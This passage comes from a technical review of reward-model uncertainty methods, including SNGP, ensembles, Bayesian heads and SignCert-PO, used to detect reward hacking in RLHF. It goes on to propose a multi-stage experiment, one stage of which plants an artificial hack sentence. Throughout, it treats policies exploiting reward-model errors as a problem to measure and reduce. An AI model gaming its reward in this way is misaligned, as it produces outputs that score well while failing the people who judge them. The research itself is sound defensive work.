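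*RewardUQ* compares the uncertainty estimates themselves more fairly, though it does not train a policy. It tests a Bayesian linear head, which applies the Laplace approximation to a single output layer, against an ensemble of 20 small neural networks on a shared backbone, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, and Monte Carlo dropout. The models were trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench.

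Each method gives every response an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident about 60 of those and 5 of its mistakes. Its score is 0.71 − 0.14 = 0.57. If it were confident about everything, its score would be 0.95 − 0.56 = 0.40, even though its accuracy would be the same.

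The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings. It fell behind the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets, so *RewardUQ* does not recommend one method overall. UltraFeedback was also used to tune every method's hyperparameters. The ensemble may have needed careful tuning to do well, while the Bayesian head's hyperparameters may have carried over better to new data, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

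The starting model mattered at least as much as the method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of small networks leave the backbone frozen, so they depended heavily on one already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general language model as the backbone, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which change the network's features. The same problem may affect any estimator that computes its uncertainty from fixed features, as SNGP does once training ends. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

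The score also ignores any correlation between the rewards, because it only checks whether their intervals overlap. Suppose two responses have rewards 0.8 apart, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.96. Intervals of half a standard deviation on each side would overlap, so the prediction would count as unconfident. But the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.28, so the model is quite confident about which response is better. The score would give an estimator no credit for tracking these correlations, which a Gaussian process layer can do.

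The Bayesian head is related to SNGP but lacks its random features, and *RewardUQ* did not test SNGP itself. *RewardUQ* also excluded reinforcement learning so that the details of policy training would not obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

### Do the gains depend on distance?

A recent experiment suggests that a single reward model can reduce hacking without measuring distance from its training data at all. Ono and colleagues ask how much the output layer's weights would have to change before a response's advantage changed sign. An advantage with the wrong sign makes training encourage a response that it should discourage. Their method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to responses whose sign is easy to flip. For a response with advantage A and final vector h, in a group whose average vector is h̄, the smallest change that flips the sign is

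Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

and the response's weight is 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution.

The distance from the group's average cancels out of this formula, so the formula does not penalise it. The reward is linear in h, so the advantage equals w · (h − h̄), where w is the vector of output weights. Δ is therefore the length of w multiplied by the absolute cosine of the angle between w and h − h̄. It measures whether the response differs from the others mainly in ways that affect the reward.

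Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that w is (1, 0) and ε is 0.3. A response that differs from the average by (2, 0) has a Δ of 1 and a weight of 0.70. One that differs by (2, 3) has the same advantage, but its Δ is 0.55 and its weight is 0.46. A hack that takes a rewarded feature to an extreme, and so differs by (20, 0), also has a Δ of 1 and a weight of 0.70, but its advantage is ten times as large. This suggests that the method protects against accidental side effects better than against exaggeration. Distance from the training data should help most with exaggeration.

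Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO on TL;DR and AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and used a gold model to measure hacking. Their baselines included an ensemble with a variance penalty and two methods that use information about the training data, AdvPO and Dai and colleagues' BSPO. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most settings. The experiment may understate any benefit from distance because the starting policy generated the preference data.

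*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* found that the hidden representations of hacked responses are outliers relative to those of the starting policy's outputs. It builds on InfoRM, a reward model trained with an information bottleneck, which is an objective that discards information not needed to predict preferences. This compression could hide some hacks, because a discarded feature cannot make a response look distant, although such a feature cannot directly raise the score either. If hacks still stand out after compression, distance in a reward model's hidden space probably carries information about them.

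The table shows how close each experiment came to testing a distance-aware estimator against an ensemble for reward hacking.

| Estimator | Does it rise with distance from the training data? | Ensemble baseline | Did the experiment measure hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP preference model (Xu and colleagues) | By design, in hidden space | None | No |
| Laplace approximation on LoRA weights (Yang and colleagues) | Intended but not guaranteed | Ordinary ensemble, compared with a Laplace ensemble | Yes, in best-of-n sampling |
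| Final-vector uncertainty and AdvPO (Zhang and colleagues) | Mainly in unfamiliar directions | Three smaller models; five LoRA adapters | Yes, in reinforcement learning |
| Bayesian linear head (*RewardUQ*) | Mainly in unfamiliar directions | 20 small networks; eight LoRA adapters | No |
| SignCert-PO (Ono and colleagues) | No | Ensemble with a variance penalty | Yes, in reinforcement learning |

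## Which experiments would decide between SNGP and ensembles?

To decide between SNGP and ensembles, researchers would need to train policies against both kinds of reward model under the same conditions, then ask people to judge the results. Nobody appears to have done this, so the design below is a proposal. It puts cheap tests first so that a team could drop a failing method before running the expensive ones. It also includes a planted hack, an artificial flaw whose frequency in the preference data the team controls, because this is the most direct way to find out whether distance from the data matters.

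### What is already available

Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 of their pretrained T5 models. This makes pretrain ensembles practical, because a team can skip pretraining, the step that takes the most compute. The team would still have to fine-tune the reward models and train the policies. The preference datasets are public, and so are the T5-large model used as the summarisation policy and the T5-XXL model behind the main judge. The Helpfulness policy and the second judge were PaLM-2 models, whose weights Google has not published, so the team would need open substitutes for them.

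The *RewardUQ* package is open source (Apache 2.0) and installs with one command. It includes the four methods compared in the *RewardUQ* paper but not SNGP, though it has a base class for adding new methods. Each model in the package returns a reward, a lower bound and an upper bound for every response. These outputs don't include the covariance between two responses' rewards, so an SNGP version would also have to return its feature vectors.

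Xu and colleagues have published the code for their SNGP preference model. The code works with PPO and has separate switches for spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process layer, so a team can remove either part. The documented settings include the cap on singular values and the kernel's amplitude, but not its length scale, so a team would have to add that setting.

This code scores responses in pairs, which removes much of SNGP's compute advantage over an ensemble. Xu and colleagues run the model on every ordered pair, which takes 12 passes for four responses and 56 for eight. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models needs 20 and 40 passes, with only one response in each input. The proposed experiment therefore uses an SNGP that scores each response separately.

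### Ten methods to compare

| Method | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | How much hacking occurs with no uncertainty estimate |
| Finetune ensemble of five | How well a cheap ensemble does |
| Pretrain ensemble of five | How well the more diverse ensemble does |
| SNGP | Whether distance-aware uncertainty does better |
| Gaussian process layer without spectral normalisation | Whether the normalisation matters |
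| Spectral normalisation with a Bayesian linear head | Whether the Gaussian process layer matters |
| Bayesian linear head alone | How well a simpler estimate does |
| Ensemble of five SNGPs | Whether the two approaches complement each other |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Whether any measure of distance would do |
| Mahalanobis distance | The same, with a different measure |

Removing the Gaussian process layer from SNGP leaves a network with no uncertainty estimate to penalise. Adding a Bayesian linear head provides one and completes a two-by-two comparison, in which each kind of output layer appears with and without spectral normalisation.

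The two distance methods take the final vectors of an ordinary reward model and need no further training. Nearest-neighbour distance is the squared distance from a response's vector to the closest training vector. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector h lies from the training mean m, allowing for how much the training vectors vary in each direction:

d² = (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m),

where S is the covariance matrix of the training vectors. A shift of 0.5 adds 25 to d² along an independent feature with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.25 along one with a standard deviation of 1. If either method stops as much reward hacking as SNGP does, there is little reason to build an SNGP.

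### Keeping the comparison fair

The experiment needs two comparisons. The first gives the SNGP and each ensemble member the same size of network, to test the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The second gives both methods about the same total compute, which matters more to a developer choosing between them. The T5 model sizes suit the second comparison well. Five base models have 1.1 billion parameters in total, compared with 0.77 billion for one large model, and five large models have 3.85 billion, compared with 3 billion for one XL model.

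Published results show why the second comparison matters. The table below compares pretrain ensembles, scored by the mean of their members, with the average single model, using figures from Eisenstein and colleagues. The first two rows are win rates against the starting policy, and the last two are the T5-XXL judge's average reward after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Five base | One large | Five large | One XL |
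|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, best of 64 | 72.1% | 79.2% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Helpfulness, best of 32 | 75.2% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR, β = 0.01 | −0.82 | 1.43 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| Helpfulness, β = 0.025 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 2.29 | 2.32 |

One large model beat an ensemble of five base models on every test, even though the ensemble had 43 per cent more parameters. One XL model and an ensemble of five large models won two tests each. At equal compute, a single larger network can therefore roughly match an ensemble without any uncertainty estimate. To show that its uncertainty estimate helped, an SNGP in this comparison would have to beat an ordinary model of its own size as well as match the ensemble.

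An ensemble and a Gaussian process layer each change the mean reward as well as the uncertainty estimate. To separate these effects, the team can combine the ensemble's mean with SNGP's variance, and SNGP's mean with the ensemble's variance. On a fixed set of responses, this needs no extra passes through the networks.

Every method would use the same penalised reward, r(y) − λ·v(y). For the ensembles and the Bayesian methods, v is the variance of the difference in reward between the response y and a stored response from the starting policy. Taking the difference removes the arbitrary constant in the reward for each prompt. For the two distance methods, v is the squared distance. Dividing v by its average on held-out responses puts the methods on a similar scale, so all of them can be tested with the same values of λ, including zero. If some methods used variances and others used standard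 deviations, a difference in results could come from the penalty rule instead of the uncertainty estimate.

Each method would get 30 tuning trials, with settings chosen on TL;DR and then fixed for Helpfulness. SNGP has more settings than an ensemble, including the length scale, the number of random features and the cap on singular values, so too few trials could make it look worse than it is. Reporting the best result after 5, 10 and 30 trials would show whether this happened.

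The choice of tuning target also matters. *RewardUQ* first rejects settings with poor calibration, then ranks the rest by a score that combines accuracy and confidence. After this tuning, its methods had similar calibration on RewardBench, with expected calibration errors below 0.1 in the two models examined closely. A test on fixed data may therefore fail to separate methods that behave differently under optimisation. In the proposed trials, the team would instead tune on the judge's score for the best of 1,024 responses, using prompts that it doesn't use again.

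### Stage one: score policies that have already hacked

The first stage tests whether each method is most uncertain about the responses that the reward model overrates most. The team would train one policy against a single reward model and another against the pretrain ensemble, both with a weak KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt every 2,000 steps in 20,000-step runs. With 1,000 prompts, the same schedule would give 50,000 responses from each policy.

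For each response, the reward model's overestimate is

[r(y) − r(y₀)] − [g(y) − g(y₀)],

where g is the gold reward and y₀ is the starting policy's response to the same prompt. The two kinds of reward may have different scales, so the team would first rescale one to match the other on ordinary responses.

A useful summary is the percentage of the most overrated tenth of responses that also fall in the tenth with the highest uncertainty under a given method. Choosing responses at random would give 10 per cent. The team should calculate this percentage separately at each saved step and plot it against KL divergence, because pooling the steps could make an uncertainty estimate look informative when it had only risen during training.

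The result also depends on which policy generated the responses. A policy trained against one ensemble member exploits that member's particular errors, which should be easy to detect from the other members' scores. If the policy was trained against the whole ensemble, its responses exploit errors the ensemble doesn't detect, which favours SNGP. A fair test needs responses from both policies and from a third trained against SNGP.

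This stage takes little compute. Xu and colleagues scored 2,985 pairs in both orders with an 8-billion-parameter model in 107 seconds on four A100 processors. At that rate, 50,000 pairs would take about half an hour, and the T5 models are smaller.

### Stage two: best-of-n with many responses

Next, the team would generate 12,500 responses to each of 500 prompts and use each method to select the best response from the same pool. The KL bound for best-of-12,500 is 8.4 nats, compared with 3.2 for best-of-64, the largest sample that Eisenstein and colleagues used. Measuring the gold reward of the selected responses at five sample sizes, from 64 upwards, would show where it begins to fall for each method.

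The judge needs to score only the chosen responses. With ten methods and five values of n, that is at most 25,000 responses out of 6.25 million.

Best-of-n can test only the hacks that the starting policy already produces. A pool of 12,500 responses has a 96 per cent chance of containing a kind of hack that the policy writes once in 4,000 responses, but only about a 1 per cent chance of containing one that it writes once in a million. Reinforcement learning can reach these rarer hacks through a series of small steps, so success in the best-of-n stage would not be enough.

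### Stage three: reinforcement learning

The third stage would train policies with about six methods: the single model, the pretrain ensemble, SNGP, the better of the two distance methods, the ensemble of SNGPs and whichever reduced version of SNGP did best. Each method would get a fixed 20,000 training steps at each of several KL weights. Eisenstein and colleagues argue for training roughly to convergence at each weight, because a partly trained policy may have a lower reward than another policy could reach at the same KL divergence.

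Their results also suggest which KL weights to use. On TL;DR with XL reward models, the judge's scores for all seven set-ups they tested fell within 0.1 of one another at β = 0.3, but spanned a range of 0.7 at β = 0.01. A strong KL penalty thus leaves a better reward model almost no room to raise the scores. Useful weights would be 0.1, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.003, the last of which is weaker than any they tried.

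The main measure is gold reward at matched KL divergence from the initial policy. Without matching, a method could look safe only because its penalty kept the policy close to the initial one. The second measure is the highest gold reward each method reaches at any penalty weight, because matching alone would be unfair to a method that lets the policy move further without harm.

The team would also track the five known hacks with the same simple measures as Eisenstein and colleagues, such as the share of responses formatted as lists.

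XSum/NLI is a useful control because the higher rewards for short summaries may have been correct. If SNGP stops the summaries from getting shorter, it may be restricting the policy in general instead of detecting reward-model errors.

### Stage four: fresh human judgements

The T5-XXL judge shares the reward models' errors and may be only slightly more accurate than they are. On Helpfulness, Eisenstein and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.5 per cent for the judge and 69.2 per cent for the average XL reward model. The last stage would therefore use new human judgements of the finished policies. Raters would see the two responses in random order, without knowing which method produced each, and would check the claims in summaries against the original post.

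Raters should judge some responses on which the two methods disagree. Suppose they examine 500 responses that only SNGP flags and 500 that only the ensemble flags. If 60 per cent of the first group are worse than the starting policy's responses, compared with 30 per cent of the second, SNGP is finding more of the real failures. Random sampling would spend most of the raters' time on responses that both methods treat alike.

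### A planted hack

A planted hack can show cleanly whether distance makes the difference, whereas natural hacks differ in too many ways at once. The team picks a closing sentence that has no bearing on quality and adds 1 to the reward of any response containing it, for every method, so that all the methods share the same error. The gold judge scores each response with the sentence removed.

The team would also insert the sentence into a chosen share of the preference data, at the same rate in preferred and rejected responses. This would change how familiar the sentence is to the reward model without teaching the model to prefer it. The team would train the starting policy to write the sentence in 1 per cent of responses, so that optimisation can find it.

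The obvious frequencies to test are 0, 1, 8 and 30 per cent, where 8 per cent matches the rate of lists in the Helpfulness data. A short calculation suggests adding two more. Suppose the sentence corresponds to one independent feature, whose weight has a prior variance of 1. A comparison informs that weight only if exactly one of the two responses contains the sentence, and then it adds at most 0.25 to the inverse of the weight's variance. With 22,000 comparisons, as in the Helpfulness experiment, the results are as follows.

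| Frequency of the sentence | Responses containing it | Informative comparisons | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 4 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 44 | 44 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 440 | 436 | 0.009 |
| 8% | 3,520 | 3,238 | 0.001 |
| 30% | 13,200 | 9,240 | 0.0004 |

Nearly all the uncertainty is gone once the sentence appears in 1 per cent of the data. With λ = 2 in these units, the penalty is larger than the bonus of 1 when the sentence never appears, slightly smaller than the bonus at 0.01 per cent, and has little effect from 0.1 per cent upwards. A real Gaussian process layer might lose its uncertainty more slowly, because what it learns about the sentence on one prompt may not fully transfer to another. Even so, tests at 0.01 and 0.1 per cent would probably be more informative than tests at 8 and 30 per cent.

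The team should write down the predictions before running the test:

| Hypothesis | Sentence absent from the data | Sentence in 1% or more of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance reveals hacks that ensembles miss | SNGP penalises it and the ensemble doesn't | Neither penalises it much |
| Ensembles already detect unfamiliar features | Both penalise it | Neither penalises it much |
| The network discards the sentence (feature collapse) | Neither penalises it | Neither penalises it |

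The second hypothesis is plausible because ensemble members with different pretraining may give quite different scores to a sentence that was not in any of their training data.

The bonus is unrealistic because real reward models learn their own errors. A more natural version would remove every summary above a certain length from the TL;DR data but keep the slight preference for longer ones. Each reward model would then have to extrapolate to score summaries longer than any it had seen. Restoring some of the long summaries would provide the higher frequencies.

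### The cost to good new answers

A large enough penalty will stop almost any hack, so the experiment also has to measure what else the penalty suppresses. One way is to remove from the Helpfulness training data every response that contains a worked example. Raters then compare pairs in which only one response contains a worked example, and the team keeps the pairs in which the raters prefer that response. The team then measures how often the plain reward ranks a pair correctly but the penalised reward reverses the ranking.

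The team should compare the methods at settings where they reject the same share of planted hacks. For example, if both reject 90 per cent of the hacks, but SNGP reverses 25 per cent of the good new answers and the ensemble reverses only 10 per cent, SNGP's extra caution isn't helping it separate hacks from good answers.

### How many prompts and training runs?

Suppose one method beats the starting policy on 90 per cent of prompts and another on 87 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of prompts for each method is

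n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13] / 0.03² ≈ 1,770.

This assumes that each method gets different prompts. Using the same prompts for both can considerably reduce the number needed. If only the first method wins on 6 per cent of prompts and only the second wins on 3 per cent, about 780 prompts are enough. Making five comparisons instead of one, with the usual correction, raises the unpaired figure to about 2,640, so the team should name SNGP against the pretrain ensemble as the one main comparison in advance.

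Human error raises the number of prompts needed much more. If each rater picks the better response 80 per cent of the time, true win rates of 90 and 87 per cent appear as 74 and 72.2 per cent, and the unpaired test needs about 9,500 prompts for each method. Taking a majority vote of three raters lowers this to about 4,400 prompts but requires over 13,000 ratings. If prompts are plentiful, collecting one rating per prompt is cheaper.

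Raters could also compare the two finished policies directly. Detecting a true 55–45 split would take about 2,200 judgements at the same error rate. This comparison is probably the best choice for the final stage, though it doesn't show whether either policy improved on the starting one.

More prompts can't make up for too few training runs. If the win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, five runs per method would give a 79 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between methods. If the standard deviation is 3 points, a similar chance would take about 17 runs per method. A small pilot should measure the standard deviation first. Testing six methods at four KL weights, with five runs of each combination, takes 120 training runs per task, which is the main reason to drop weak methods earlier.

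The released checkpoints include only five pretraining seeds at each size, enough for five separate SNGPs but only one pretrain ensemble of five. A team can fine-tune that ensemble again with new seeds, but every version will share the same five pretrained networks. The experiment would therefore understate how much the results for pretrain ensembles depend on which pretrained networks they contain.

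### Results that would count against each method

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The pretrain ensemble penalises the absent sentence as reliably as SNGP does | Ensembles don't have the blind spot that motivates SNGP |
| Nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance matches SNGP | Distance may help, but SNGP is unnecessary |
| SNGP does equally well without spectral normalisation | Pretrained features preserve enough distance by themselves |
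| SNGP trails the ensemble by 3 points or more in human judgements | The case for replacing ensembles fails |
| SNGP leads by 3 points or more, at equal network size and at equal compute | Ensembles should no longer be the default |
| SNGP detects the planted hack but not the natural ones | Distance works as intended, but most real hacks are too close to the data |

The 3-point margins are differences in win rate against the starting policy at matched KL divergence, and the confidence interval for the difference should exclude zero. SNGP should meet this standard on both TL;DR and Helpfulness, since a lead on only one could reflect the settings chosen for that dataset.

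If SNGP used one network of the same size as each ensemble member, a tie would favour it because it would need only about a fifth of the compute. However, failing to find a difference does not establish a tie. With five runs for each method and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 2.2 points either side of the observed difference. If SNGP trails by half a point, the interval runs from −2.7 to +1.7, which rules out a 3-point loss. If it trails by 2 points, the interval runs from −4.2 to +0.2, and the team needs more runs before it can call the methods equal.

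These results would apply most directly to T5 reward models of up to 3 billion parameters. A team could repeat the SNGP, distance and finetune-ensemble tests on a larger, more recent language model, but a pretrain ensemble would need several versions of that model, each pretrained with a different seed.
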